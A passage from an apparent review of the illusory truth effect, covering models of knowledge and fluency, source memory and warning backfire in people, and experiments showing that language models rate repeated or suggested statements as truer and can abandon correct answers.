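|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Known to be true | 90% | 92% | 92% |
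| Known to be false | 10% | 12% | 28% |

Only statements that people know to be false can distinguish the models. When people don't know whether a statement is true, they have no knowledge to override, and when they know it is true, knowledge and fluency lead to the same answer.

To fit a model, researchers count the "true" answers in each condition, and a program searches for the values of *K*, *F* and *G* that bring the predicted counts closest to the real ones. A statistical test shows whether the remaining mismatch is larger than chance would produce. Without restrictions the models could fit almost anything, so Fazio and colleagues let *K* differ between known and unknown statements but not change with repetition, and let *F* change with repetition but not with knowledge. Under these restrictions the fluency-first model fitted better. They concluded that people sometimes rely on ease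 even when they have the knowledge to answer, and called this "knowledge neglect".

Anat Shechter and Karl Christoph Klauer raise two objections to this conclusion in *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (December 2025). The technical one is that *F* and *G* appear in the knowledge-first model only in the combination *b*, so many pairs of values fit equally well and the data can't determine either one.

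The more important objection is that Fazio and colleagues gave *K* the same value for true and false statements. A true statement matches what a person has stored more closely than a false one does, which makes the memory easier to find. With a false statement, the person must also notice the conflict. Someone who would choose "kilt" over "sari" if offered both might not think of kilts when reading a sentence about saris. Fazio and colleagues checked each participant's knowledge by offering both versions, so they may have overestimated how much people could retrieve when they saw the falsehood alone. Their norms were also lenient, since a falsehood counted as "known" if 60% of people had answered correctly.

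The equations show why this assumption matters. Subtract the rate of "true" answers to false statements from the rate for true ones, and the knowledge-first model gives a gap of *K*, which repetition can't change. The fluency-first model gives (1 − *F*)*K*, so the gap should shrink as repetition raises *F*. A shrinking gap therefore seems to favour fluency first. But if people retrieve knowledge with probability *K<sub>t</sub>* for true statements and a smaller probability *K<sub>f</sub>* for false ones, the gap in the knowledge-first model becomes:

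$$K_t-(K_t-K_f)\,b$$

Repetition raises *b*, so this gap shrinks too. *Multinomial Models of the Repetition-Based Truth Effect*, a preprint that reports three experiments, also doesn't settle which model is right. Its results support the fluency-first model's prediction that repetition makes people worse at telling true from false, but they can't rule out the other model if people know more about true statements than about false ones.

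When Shechter and Klauer reanalysed seven earlier data sets with their revised models, neither model fitted clearly better. They then ran two experiments, with 324 people in all, designed to separate the models. In the first, 198 people judged true statements, plausible falsehoods and absurd falsehoods. The fluency-first model predicts that repetition should raise belief in absurd falsehoods as much as in other statements. Repetition did raise belief in them, but by less than for the other two kinds. The knowledge-first model fitted the answers well, while the fluency-first model fitted them badly, even in a version that allowed repetition to increase fluency less for absurd statements.

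In the second experiment, 126 students in Germany read a cue before each statement. A student judging whether a helicopter is an aircraft without an engine, for example, might first read that helicopters need fuel and gliders don't, or an irrelevant fact. The helpful cues made students much more accurate but didn't reduce the effect of repetition. The knowledge-first model again fitted better, but this time its predictions also differed from the data by more than chance would explain. Repetition raised belief in true statements more than in false ones, which neither model predicts.

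The new data favour the knowledge-first model, more convincingly in the first experiment than in the second. However, both models assume that either knowledge or ease alone decides each answer. Repetition might instead add a constant amount to an inner sense of plausibility. Its visible effect would then be smaller for absurd statements, whether or not people consult their knowledge first. The first experiment can't exclude this possibility.

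It also doesn't show that knowledge protects people completely, since even absurd falsehoods seemed slightly more true after repetition. Under the knowledge-first model, this happens when people fail to retrieve what they know. That makes the person who can name the kilt less puzzling than Fazio and colleagues suggested, because someone can know a fact without recalling it when they read a false sentence. Motivation may not help much either. *The Role of Motivation and Prior Knowledge in the Illusory Truth Effect*, a thesis, found that a cue intended to motivate people left the effect unchanged, even when they had relevant knowledge.

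Firm opinions don't prevent the effect. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* reports two experiments in which people who accept climate science read claims typical of scientists and of sceptics, then rated them 15 minutes later. One earlier exposure raised ratings of the sceptical claims by about 0.5 points on a six-point scale in one experiment and 0.6 in the other, with no reliable difference from the rise for the scientific claims. The rise for sceptical claims was around 70% of the gap in ratings between new sceptical claims and new scientific ones. Participants still found the sceptical claims less believable overall. Because people can oppose a position without knowing that a particular claim is false, this result doesn't decide between the two models.

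### Judging truth at the first encounter

If people often fail to use what they know, prompting them to use it when they first see a statement may help. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, tested this with claims about invented brands. In one experiment, 527 people simply read the claims, and shortly afterwards they rated those claims as truer than new ones. In the other, 519 people judged whether each claim was true as they read it, and later rated those claims and new ones as about equally true.

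Judging a statement's truth at first exposure can protect people from the repetition effect even when they have no relevant knowledge to retrieve, as with claims about brands that don't exist. Bell and colleagues suggest that people may sometimes remember their first verdict and rely on that instead of on how easy the statement is to process. This would also explain why the protection wears off. *The Trajectory of Truth* cites an experiment by Nadarevic and Erdfelder in which people who had judged truth at exposure showed no effect after ten minutes but a clear one after a week. Hasher and colleagues' participants also judged every statement when they first saw it, and still showed the effect two weeks later.

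The protection may come partly from a wish to be consistent. Someone who marked a claim "probably false" a few minutes earlier may repeat that answer even if the claim now feels more plausible.

### What truth ratings show about belief

A truth rating records how someone responds to a sentence when asked about it. Justin Mikell and Derek Powell argue in *Illusory implications* that this is not enough to show a change of belief. If repetition makes a sentence feel easier and people take that ease as a sign of truth, their ratings will rise, but they may not have come to believe anything new. A real belief should also affect what else a person expects. For example, someone who believes that the Tour de France has taken place every year since 1903 should expect it to have continued through both world wars.

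They therefore tested statements that people had not seen but that followed from or conflicted with falsehoods they had seen. Ratings rose for statements that followed from a falsehood and, as with the space shuttle Columbia, fell for those that conflicted with one, which is hard to explain by ease of processing. Two of the three experiments had already appeared in a conference paper, and the third had stricter controls. In the third, participants picked which of two statements the average person would find more believable, with constant reminders that either could be false, and Mikell and Powell excluded anyone who failed a check on their attention or understanding. Among the remaining 475 people, the effect was a little over a third as large as in the second experiment. It was barely distinguishable from zero, and it was indistinguishable from zero in a simpler analysis that sorted the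 answers into "true" and "false".

This is some evidence that a single exposure can change what people infer as well as how a sentence feels. The other experiments used repeated exposures and long delays, but they are weaker evidence about belief because their participants rated the original sentences. There is also some evidence that repetition affects more than ratings. Udry and Barber report that it makes people more willing to share news headlines, though people can share a headline for many reasons besides believing it.

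These experiments do not show whether the beliefs last. *The Trajectory of Truth* followed people for a month, but it tested only repeated sentences, and most of the effect had gone by then. Mikell and Powell tested inferences, but only within a single session. To show that repetition leaves a lasting belief, an experiment would have to test whether people still draw conclusions from a falsehood weeks after they last saw it.

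## Experiments on people: familiarity without memory of the source

Skurnik, Yoon and colleagues (2005) point out in *How Warnings about False Claims Become Recommendations* that someone who doesn't know whether shark cartilage helps arthritis might trust the claim less if they remember it from a tabloid headline than if they remember it as a doctor's advice. But people often remember a claim much better than they remember its source. The claim then feels familiar, and they recall nothing that would count against it.

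In these experiments, people are given items whose source is a reason to reject them, such as statements labelled "false", and are tested later. Experimenters infer familiarity from how often people call an item true, famous or old when they seem not to recollect its source. They infer recollection from correct answers about the source or from people's own reports of remembering.

### How people work out where a memory came from

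In the source-monitoring framework of Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (*Source Monitoring*, 1993), people have to infer where a memory came from. The main rule, according to the online scientific vocabulary Loterre, is that people attribute a memory to a real event if it is rich in perceptual detail, feelings, and a sense of time and place, and to imagination if it contains more traces of their own thinking. You might decide this way whether you took your medication this morning or only thought about taking it, an example from an encyclopedia entry also titled *Source Monitoring*.

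People also check their memories against general knowledge. For example, you can dismiss a remembered conversation as imaginary if you have never met the other person. How carefully people check depends on what they need the memory for, so a witness in court has reason to check more carefully than someone retelling a joke.

Errors about the source should be most common when a memory contains little detail, or when two sources would have left similar details. Huang and Shanks (2021), in *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information*, review evidence for both predictions. Ageing and inattention during the first encounter each harm memory for the source more than recognition of the item, and people confuse sources that resemble each other.

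Familiarity alone should be of little help when you need to know where a claim came from. As Yonelinas (2001) explains, you can use it to distinguish an item you have met from one you haven't, but not to separate two equally familiar items that came from different sources. If an honest friend and a habitual liar each tell you one obscure fact, both facts will feel about equally familiar the next day, and you will have to recollect who told you each one to know which to doubt.

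### How unknown names come to seem famous

Few people have heard of Sebastian Weisdorf, but he can seem famous to someone who read his name a few minutes earlier. Jacoby, Woloshyn and Kelley (1989), in *Becoming Famous Without Being Recognized*, had students read a list of names aloud and then judge which names in a second list belonged to famous people. The researchers chose moderately famous people, such as Christopher Wren and Minnie Pearl, so that students would often have to rely on familiarity.

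In the first experiment, 64 students read a first list of names, half of which were famous. Half the students read it with full attention, and the others read it while listening for runs of three odd numbers in a stream of digits. Having read a non-famous name made students about twice as likely to call it famous (25%, compared with 13% or 14% for new names), and dividing their attention didn't change this. Dividing their attention did reduce their recognition of the old names, from 65% to 43%.

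The second experiment turned recollection and familiarity against each other. All 40 names on the first list were non-famous, and the experimenters told students so before the fame test. Anyone who recollected reading a name could be sure that it was not famous, but anyone who merely found it familiar might think it was. The third experiment used the same lists but moved the distraction, so that everyone read the names with full attention and half the students listened for digits while judging fame. Students called these shares of the names famous:

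| Condition | Famous names | New non-famous names | Old non-famous names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2, full attention | 62% | 31% | 19% |
| Experiment 2, distracted while reading | 49% | 17% | 27% |
| Experiment 3, full attention | 54% | 18% | 13% |
| Experiment 3, distracted while judging | 49% | 14% | 28% |

With full attention, reading a name earlier made it seem less famous. With divided attention, it made the name seem more famous.

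Jacoby and colleagues also estimated how often students called an old name famous when they did not recognise it. In the second experiment, students with full attention recognised 63% of the old names on a separate memory test. If they called none of those famous, the 19% they did call famous came from the other 37%, which is 0.19 / 0.37, or 51%, of the unrecognised names. For distracted students the figure is 39%. The equivalent figures for new names are 31% and 19%, so having read a name added 20 percentage points in both groups. The calculation assumes that students used their memory of the list whenever they had it. Jacoby and colleagues suspect that they often didn't, but the comparison still holds if this happened equally in both groups.

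The third experiment shows that even when people have stored the source, they need attention to look for it. More than a third of the students given a listening task while judging fame did too badly at it to be included. These excluded students made fame judgements like those of students with full attention, perhaps because they couldn't stop checking their memory.

People can also discount familiarity when they can see what caused it. *Attention, memory and consciousness* (Balota, 2026) describes an experiment in which Jacoby and Whitehouse showed a word before each item in a recognition test. When the word matched the test item but appeared too briefly to notice, people more often mistook a new item for one they had studied. When the matching word stayed on screen for half a second, they made this mistake less often.

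Familiarity is better evidence that a name is famous than that a sentence is true, because being widely known is part of being famous.

### Measuring the two processes

The false-fame experiments show that recollection can oppose familiarity, but they don't directly estimate how much each contributes. Jacoby's process dissociation procedure, the one with the red and green words, does. In a 1991 experiment that Balota describes, people read some words and solved others as anagrams, then heard a second set of words. On the inclusion test, they had to accept any word from either set. On the exclusion test, they had to accept only words they had heard, so recollecting that a word came from the first set was a reason to reject it.

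As with the red and green words, *R*, the chance of recollecting a word, is the difference between the two tests in how often people accept words from the first set. *F*, the chance that a word feels familiar, follows from *R* and the exclusion test. Dividing people's attention lowered the estimates of *R* but barely changed those of *F*. Balota reports that across 20 studies, conditions such as divided attention and old age changed *R* by 0.24 on average and *F* by only 0.002. The procedure is still in use. *Towards a unified theory of false memory for similar episodes*, published in 2026, describes a version in which people study words and must later reject any that have changed from singular to plural or vice versa.

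These estimates depend heavily on the assumption that recollection and familiarity are independent. Suppose people recollect 40% of the words and find 50% familiar overall, but the two are correlated, so that 65% of the recollected words are familiar and only 40% of the others. People then accept 0.6 × 0.4, or 24%, of the first set on the exclusion test and 64% on the inclusion test. The procedure estimates *R* correctly but puts *F* at 0.40 instead of 0.50.

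Tim Curran and Douglas Hintzman found correlations of this kind between the estimates. They also found that longer study raised *R* but lowered *F*, which should not happen if the two are independent. Jacoby replied that their instructions had encouraged people to answer with the first word that came to mind and only then check whether they recognised it. He reproduced the opposite effects on *R* and *F* with those instructions, but not with instructions that discouraged the check. *Some Problems With the Process-Dissociation Approach to Memory* reports that estimates of familiarity changed with the mix of items on the test and with people's attention, even though the procedure treats familiarity as automatic.

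There is good evidence that distraction harms recollection more than familiarity, because the false-fame experiments support the same conclusion without using these equations. The exact values of *R* and *F* in any one experiment are much less certain.

### When the source is a liar

Begg, Anas and Farinacci applied this approach to judgements of truth in *Dissociation of Processes in Belief* (1992). Their four experiments paired obscure statements with truthful or lying sources, so that anyone who remembered the source would know whether the statement was true. Mitchell, Dodson and Schacter summarise the findings in *fMRI Evidence for the Role of Recollection in Suppressing Misattribution Errors* (2005). When statements had been presented as false, people later judged them true more often than false. People also judged unlabelled statements they had seen before to be truer than new ones.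 Distracting people, or making the sources harder to tell apart, increased these errors.

A little arithmetic shows how a warning can fail in this way. Let *s* be the chance that someone recalls the source, and *f* the chance that they say "true" because the statement feels familiar when they don't recall it. Someone who recalls a lying source always says "false", so:

$$P(\text{“true”}\mid\text{labelled false})=(1-s)f,\qquad P(\text{“true”}\mid\text{labelled true})=s+(1-s)f$$

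Suppose that *f* is 0.7 and that people call half of all new statements true:

| Statement | Source often recalled (*s* = 0.4) | Source rarely recalled (*s* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled true | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Labelled false | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| New | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With the better memory, the label makes people less likely to believe the statement than if they had never seen it, but with the worse memory they are more likely to believe it, even though the label was just as clear when they read it. If people call new statements true at rate *n*, seeing the labeled statement makes them more likely to believe it when *s* is below 1 − *n*/*f*, or about 0.29 here. The formula uses only people's answers, so it could also describe source tests on language models.

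Mitchell and colleagues' own experiment provides a rough check on the formula. They asked 12 people to memorise obscure statements, such as one about how long it takes to hard-boil an ostrich egg, along with a label of "true", "false" or "neutral". Later, the participants judged 80% of the statements labelled "true" to be true, compared with 26% of those labelled "false". Subtracting gives an *s* of 0.54, and 0.26 / 0.46 gives an *f* of about 0.57. The neutral label gave participants no verdict to recall, so the formula predicts that they would judge about 57% of those statements true, and they actually judged 53% true.

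The labels worked most of the time. Of the statements people called either true or false, they called 63% of the new ones true but only 31% of those labelled false. As shares of all statements, the figures are closer, at 29% and 26%, because people could also answer "neither" and did so for 54% of the new statements.

The same experiment scanned participants' brains for signs of recollection while they studied and judged the statements. During study, the left hippocampus and a frontal region on both sides of the brain were more active for statements labelled false that participants later rejected than for those they failed to reject. There was no such difference for statements labelled true, which people can judge correctly from familiarity alone. This fits the evidence from patients who lost recollection after damage to the hippocampus.

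The sample was very small, though. "Failed to reject" also included answers of "neither", so the comparison isn't purely between resisting the illusion and falling for it. During the judgement phase, no region was more active for correct rejections than for failures until the researchers matched the trials for response time, which left only eight usable participants.

Unlike a liar, an unreliable source may say some things that are true. *Reading is believing* (2011) reports five experiments in which undergraduates read statements from one reliable and one unreliable source. Repetition made statements from both sources seem more valid, whether the undergraduates learned that a source was unreliable before or after reading its statements.

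If *r* is the chance that someone who recalls the source still says "true", the rate becomes *sr* + (1 − *s*)*f*. With *f* at 0.7, suppose *r* is 0.9 for the reliable source and 0.5 for the unreliable one. If people recall the source 10% of the time, they will call 72% of the reliable source's statements true and 68% of the unreliable one's. Both figures are well above the 50% for new statements, and the four-point gap between them would be easy to miss. The formula can also account for the few studies in the 2026 meta-analysis in which signs of an unreliable source reversed the effect, provided people remembered the source and trusted it very little.

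### Do repeated warnings backfire?

Repeating a warning should make it easier to remember, but it also makes the claim it warns against more familiar. To see which matters more, Skurnik and colleagues showed health claims such as "Aspirin destroys tooth enamel" to 32 younger adults, aged 18 to 25, and 32 older adults, aged 71 to 86. Each claim was followed by the word "true" or "false". Some claims appeared with their labels once and others three times. Either half an hour or three days later, participants sorted the claims, mixed with new ones, into "true", "false" and "new". The researchers thought it unethical to present false medical claims, so they used only claims that medical websites supported, which meant the "false" labels were wrong.

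Participants called these shares of the claims labelled false "true":

| Group and delay | One label | Three labels |
|---|---|---|
| Older adults, 30 minutes | 28% | 17% |
| Older adults, 3 days | 28% | 40% |
| Younger adults, 3 days | 24% | 14% |

The older adults had taken in the labels, since seeing a label three times rather than once helped them after half an hour. After three days the extra repetitions hurt them, though they still helped younger adults. The older adults' figures can be reproduced if repetition raises *f* from 0.56 to 0.80, the chance of recalling a label seen once is 0.50 at both delays, and the chance of recalling a label seen three times falls from 0.79 after half an hour to 0.50 after three days. Other values would also fit.

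This result is hard to reconcile with Gilbert's proposal that people first believe an idea and must then "unbelieve" it. If unbelieving means attaching a "false" tag in memory, three warnings should make the tag more likely to be present after either delay.

In a second experiment, with 51 younger and 31 older adults, some people saw a claim twice with question marks, then a third time labelled false. Twenty minutes later, older adults called 35% of these claims true, compared with 24% of claims they had seen only once, labelled false. Younger adults also remembered the labels less well after three showings, but they showed no bias towards "true".

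The first experiment is famous, but its evidence is limited. Each older adult saw only nine claims labelled false three times and nine labelled false once, so a rise from 28% to 40% is about one extra mistake per person. About 16 older adults took the test after three days. People also had to sort claims from memory, which is not quite the same as saying what they believe. But a 1999 experiment by Jacoby found a similar result with simpler materials. People had to accept words they had heard and reject words they had seen. Seeing a word more often made younger adults less likely to accept it by mistake and older adults more likely to.

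*Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* defines a "familiarity backfire effect" as a correction making people believe a falsehood more than they did before, or more than people who never encountered the falsehood. Skurnik and colleagues compared three warnings with one, so their result doesn't meet this definition. The paper recognises only one clear demonstration, an unpublished study by Skurnik, Yoon and Schwarz, who gave people a flyer of myths and facts about the flu vaccine. Half an hour later, these people misremembered many of the myths as facts and thought worse of the vaccine than people who had not seen the flyer.

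Later work gives little reason to expect corrections to backfire as a rule. Kemp, Loaiza and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting fake news headlines after repeated exposure*, cite a meta-analysis that found many reports of backfire came from small studies or unreliable measurements. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* notes that most of the few positive results came from tests given after a one-week delay. Its second experiment therefore added a week's delay, since familiarity should outlast recollection.

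But familiarity also fades, as *The Trajectory of Truth* found, and this may be why backfire is hard to reproduce. In the arithmetic above, people who recall the source only 10% of the time call 63% of the false statements true when *f* is 0.7. If *f* has fallen to 0.55 by then, they call just under 50% true, and the backfire disappears. Backfire occurs only if people forget the source while the claim is still quite familiar.

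In Kemp and colleagues' second experiment, 102 younger and 102 older adults read fake headlines once or three times, then read accurate headlines that corrected them. About a day later, they recalled the accurate details equally well whether they had seen the fake version once or three times, and repetition made them better at remembering that there had been a correction. They mistakenly gave fake details more often after three exposures, but only when they had forgotten the correction. The effect of repetition on these mistakes did not differ reliably between the age groups.

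This fits the idea that familiarity misleads people when recollection fails. It also shows why repeating fake headlines can do no harm on average, since repetition helps people remember the corrections but makes mistakes more likely when they forget them. The comparison between remembered and forgotten corrections is only correlational, however, and headlines with memorable corrections may differ in other ways. The study also differs from Skurnik and colleagues' first experiment. Kemp and colleagues repeated the fake headlines but not the corrections, and the corrections carried no "false" label. Their older participants, aged 62 to 75, were younger than Skurnik's, and Kemp and colleagues suspect that online studies attract unusually capable older people.

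### One memory signal or two?

Some psychologists think recognition rests on a single graded signal, rather than on the separate processes of recollection and familiarity used in the arithmetic so far. *The list strength effect in source memory* (Osth, 2018) discusses models in which a test item is compared with everything in memory at once, producing a single number. A person says "old" if that number is above a threshold. On this view, people who say they "remember" an item just have a stronger signal than people who say they merely "know" they have met it. *Behavioral and neural evidence for masked conceptual priming of recollection* reports the argument that even confidence ratings and source judgements might reflect this one dimension of strength.

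Source memory seems to come in degrees. Hicks, Marsh and Ritschel, in *The role of recollection and partial information in source monitoring*, found that people who named the right source often said they only "knew" they had met the item, which suggests that a vague memory can be enough. Huang and Shanks had people identify words that slowly became clearer on a screen, and then say how the words had originally appeared. People identified words faster when they went on to get the source right. This suggests that ease of processing is related to source memory, although paying more attention to a word at first could improve both source memory and later identification.

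Some two-process theories predict that strengthening some items on a list will make the others harder to recollect. Osth also tested this prediction and found no such effect on source memory.

Two-process theorists reply that a single strength value can't explain the butcher on the bus. You are certain you have met him, so the signal must be strong, but you can't recall where. They also point to patients who lost either recollection or familiarity and largely kept the other, and to experiments in which one kind of hidden cue increased "remember" answers while another increased "know" answers. Huang and Shanks accept that some of this evidence is strong, but note that the most telling laboratory result, in which one change affected the two kinds of answer in opposite directions, has not always replicated.

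John Wixted and Laura Mickes have proposed a compromise. Their model keeps recollection and familiarity as separate processes but treats both as graded, and people recognise an item when the combined strength of the two signals is high enough. This allows for partial recollection, as well as strong familiarity without memory of the context.

All these theories allow someone to find a claim familiar but forget that a liar told it to them, though they differ on how often that should happen. In Osth's models, recognising an item and remembering its source depend on much the same matching process, so whatever improves one should usually improve the other. If recollection and familiarity are separate processes, recollection can fail while familiarity stays high. This second view more easily explains Skurnik and colleagues' results with older adults. After three days, repetition still helped them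 tell old claims from new ones, but it also made them more likely to remember a "false" claim as true.

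## Experiments on language models: repeating a statement in the prompt

Prompt experiments can test whether repeating a statement raises a language model's truth ratings. They use the number of times the statement has appeared as a stand-in for familiarity, and measure judged truth by the model's rating or answer. People who come to believe a liar's claim have often forgotten where they heard it, but these experiments can't reproduce that forgetting because the earlier text stays available to the model.

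### The first test

Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023), in *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, ran the same experiment on 1,000 people and 1,000 simulated participants, each a separate run of OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3. They wrote 100 statements, such as "Orchids grow wild in every continent". Each participant rated 32 statements in an exposure phase and 32 in a test phase, with 16 appearing in both. Each rating was on a six-point scale for truth, interest, importance or sentiment (from very sad to very cheerful). Participants might rate a statement first for interest and then for truth, as in many experiments on people, or for truth both times.

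A model retains nothing from one prompt to the next, so the researchers had to include the exposure phase in the test prompt. They collected the exposure ratings with a first prompt. In a second prompt, they listed those ratings, for example by noting that the participant had earlier rated the interest of "Most frogs are green" as "quite uninteresting", and then asked for new ratings.

Let *r* be a statement's average rating from participants who had not seen it before, and *r′* its average from those who had. Griffin and colleagues fitted a straight line to the 100 pairs of averages:

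$$r' = r + \text{offset} + \text{tilt}\times(r-3.5)$$

The midpoint of the scale is 3.5, so the offset is the predicted rise for a statement that starts there. The tilt is how much the predicted rise changes with the starting point. If the tilt is negative, statements that already seemed true gain less.

For truth, the offset was 0.26 for people and 0.54 for the model, and the tilts were −0.15 and −0.18. A statement that people rated 2 when it was new would gain about 0.49 points when repeated, while one they rated 5 would gain 0.04. For the model, statements with the same initial ratings would gain 0.81 and 0.27. The model's offset is about twice as large, but the 95% intervals overlap (0.12 to 0.39 for people, 0.22 to 0.95 for the model), so the model may not be more susceptible than people.

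Exposure had no reliable effect on ratings of interest, sentiment or importance in people or the model, so the effect on truth ratings was not part of a general tendency to rate familiar statements higher. The effect also disappeared in both groups when they rated a statement's truth both times. In people, this fits the evidence that judging truth at first exposure gives some protection against the effect. The model could have copied its earlier truth rating, which was in the prompt.

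The model's ratings match people's better on average than for individual statements. The model gave "Spiders have exactly six legs" an average truth rating of 6.0, the top of the scale, while people gave it 2.0. The effect of exposure also varied much more from statement to statement in the model than in people, and Griffin and colleagues warn that a different list of statements might not give the same result.

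### Four newer models and a simulated news feed

Bouleimen and colleagues later used the same 100 statements to test four small models. They told each model that it was a Twitter user and showed it five feeds of four posts. One statement appeared in every feed, and the other 15 posts appeared once each. The model had to reshare, comment on or ignore each post. Then, in the same conversation, it rated the repeated statement and three new ones on a seven-point scale. The researchers built ten versions of the feeds for each statement and ran each version three times, which gave 336,000 ratings.

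Similar rises on all four scales would point to mere exposure, whereas an illusory truth effect should raise truth ratings by more than the others. The average differences between repeated and new statements were:

| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b-it | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
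| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Bouleimen and colleagues conclude that Gemma shows an illusory truth effect and Qwen shows a mere exposure effect. GPT-5-nano shows neither, since its differences for truth and importance are indistinguishable from zero. Llama's truth ratings rose slightly while its other ratings fell, which fits neither pattern.

The contrast between Gemma and Qwen is less clear than it appears in the table. Bouleimen and colleagues also fitted Griffin's formula, with the midpoint moved to 4. At the more random output setting, Gemma's offset was 0.87 for truth and 0.88 for importance. The two analyses differ because the table averages over all statements, whatever their initial ratings, while the offset describes a statement that starts at 4. Gemma gave new statements an average of 3.78 for truth but 4.52 for importance, and its importance ratings had a steep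 tilt of −0.55, so high ratings rose much less than low ones. With these averages, the formula gives a rise of about 0.95 for truth and 0.60 for importance, close to the values in the table.

Gemma's truth ratings therefore seem to have risen more than its importance ratings mainly because they started lower. For statements that start at the midpoint, Gemma looks much like Qwen, whose offsets were 0.91 for truth and 1.00 for importance. One result does support the original classification. Ten of the 100 statements were opinions, such as "Bob Dylan is not a good singer", and repeating these raised Qwen's truth ratings by 0.50 but did not raise Gemma's, though ten statements are too few to settle the question.

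Repetition also explains little of the variation between individual ratings. The model, the scale and repetition together accounted for 6.4% of the variance. Differences between statements accounted for another 24.3%, and differences between the surrounding feeds for 25.3%. The other posts in a feed therefore affected a typical rating far more than repetition did. A rise of one point can still be real, since an average effect can be large in two models and nearly absent in the other two. The number of ratings also overstates the evidence, because rerunning an identical prompt gave practically the same answers.

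### Other reasons for a higher rating

Neither experiment measured fluency. A second copy of a sentence is usually much easier for a model to predict than the first, so repetition almost certainly raised the statements' log-probabilities. But neither group of researchers recorded log-probabilities or checked whether the statements that gained most in probability also gained most in rated truth. GPT-5-nano's null result is hard to explain by fluency alone, because the repeated posts were presumably easier for it to predict too, yet it did not rate them as truer.

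The models had also responded to the statements before judging them. In a sample conversation that Bouleimen and colleagues published, the model was shown five feeds and in two of them reshared the claim that a small number of women see extra colours. It then rated the claim "possibly true". It may have been staying consistent with its own reposts. Researchers could test this by showing the same feeds without asking for reactions, or by inserting reactions that express doubt. Griffin's human participants had also responded to the statements, but they could not see their earlier ratings.

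The news-feed experiment only compares five appearances of a statement with none, so it can't show whether repetition has any effect beyond that of a single mention.

Imitation is harder to rule out. Griffin and colleagues describe a "parrot" explanation, in which the training text contains traces of people believing what they have heard before and the model reproduces the pattern. This is plausible in both experiments because one prompt simulates someone taking a survey and the other tells the model to be a social media user, so the model could raise its rating because it predicts that such a person would. They also consider an explanation closer to the human one, in which some internal trace of the earlier encounter makes the model more likely to answer "true". Ratings alone can't distinguish the two explanations. Changing the role would help, because a rise that disappears when the model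 answers as a fact-checker is more likely to be imitation.

### When the model already knows the answer

The illusory truth effect is most worrying when it overrides knowledge, but the average ratings above combine claims that the models could have rejected with claims they had no way to check. Fastowski and Kasneci (2024), in *Understanding Knowledge Drift in LLMs through Misinformation*, tested only questions that a model had already answered correctly. They put a false statement before the question, such as "Alfred Hitchcock directed 2001: A Space Odyssey", and repeated it up to ten times. The models then answered this share of the questions correctly:

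| Copies of the false statement | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 | Mistral-7B | LLaMA-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 98% | 100% | 83% |
| 1 | 92% | 78% | 52% | 36% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 35% | 23% |
| 5 | 71% | 59% | 29% | 18% |
| 10 | 69% | 58% | 27% | 16% |

GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, which Bouleimen and colleagues call "resilient", were so only in comparison with Mistral and LLaMA. GPT-4o still gave wrong answers to almost a third of the questions it had previously answered correctly. Most of the drop in accuracy for Mistral and LLaMA came with the first copy of the false statement, whereas GPT-4o's accuracy fell more with the second copy than with the first. Going from five copies to ten made little difference for any of the four models.

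A model that answers wrongly here may be going along with what the user seems to believe rather than treating the falsehood as true. When Fastowski and Kasneci asked for the "true and exact" answer instead of just the exact one, ten copies of the false statement lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 18 percentage points instead of 30, so part of the drop depended on how the model interpreted the request. The new wording barely reduced the drop for LLaMA.

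The models also became more confident in their wrong answers as the number of copies increased. Fastowski and Kasneci suggest that repetition convinces the models. Copying could also explain the increase, because a name that appears ten times just before the question is easy to copy, and copying it would give its tokens a high probability. The averages also cover different questions, because the set of wrong answers changes with the number of copies.

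Why would a model abandon an answer it had? Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, offer a quantitative account, based on more than ten million trials with twelve models. They recorded the probability that a model gave to each answer before it saw any suggestion, then showed it a suggested answer. Suppose that *q* stands for the probabilities before the suggestion and *p* for those after it, *v* is the suggested answer and *y* the correct one. Their law is then:

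$$\log\frac{p(v)}{p(y)} = w\,\log\frac{q(v)}{q(y)} + t$$

Here *t* is the push from the suggestion, and *w* is how much of the model's original preference remains. A reasoner who follows Bayes' theorem has a *w* of 1. On arithmetic problems, the models had *w* values between 0.20 and 0.65.

Suppose a model gives the right answer ten times the probability of a wrong one, these are the only two candidates, and someone suggests the wrong one with a push of 1.5. A Bayesian reasoner would then give the wrong answer a probability of about 31%. A model with a *w* of 0.4 would give it 64% and change its answer.

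These experiments come closer to measuring fluency because they record how probable the model found each answer beforehand. Wrong answers that a model already found probable were more persuasive. A Bayesian reasoner would also accept such answers more readily, so this alone is not an error. The models err by giving too little weight to the probabilities they assigned before the suggestion. They may also fail to use their own checks. On some logic problems, models that had correctly rejected an answer in a separate test still adopted it 93 to 100% of the time when someone suggested it.

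### Why repetition levels off

In *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that copies of a statement in a prompt don't each count as fresh evidence to a model. They repeated an asserted answer up to 1,000 times in prompts for six models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Some answers changed almost at once, others changed only after many copies, and some never changed. If every copy counted as fresh evidence, enough copies should eventually overturn any answer, because under the assumptions used earlier, each independent report from a source that is right 70% of the time adds about 0.85 to the log-odds of a claim, without limit.

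A model combines information from earlier tokens through attention, which takes a weighted average. Extra copies of the assertion increase its share of that average, but the share can't exceed 100%. In a simplified case where the rest of the prompt carries as much weight as ten copies, one copy gets 9% of the attention, ten get 50%, 100 get 91% and 1,000 get 99%. As the share levels off, the output settles towards a fixed value. Hu and colleagues prove that the output settles in this way through every layer of an idealised model with an unlimited prompt. Whether the final value favours the asserted answer or the original one depends on the question and the model.

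Limiting the influence of copies makes sense, since copies add no evidence. But in this proof the limit comes from averaging, so it doesn't require the model to detect the repetition.

### Repetition or apparent agreement?

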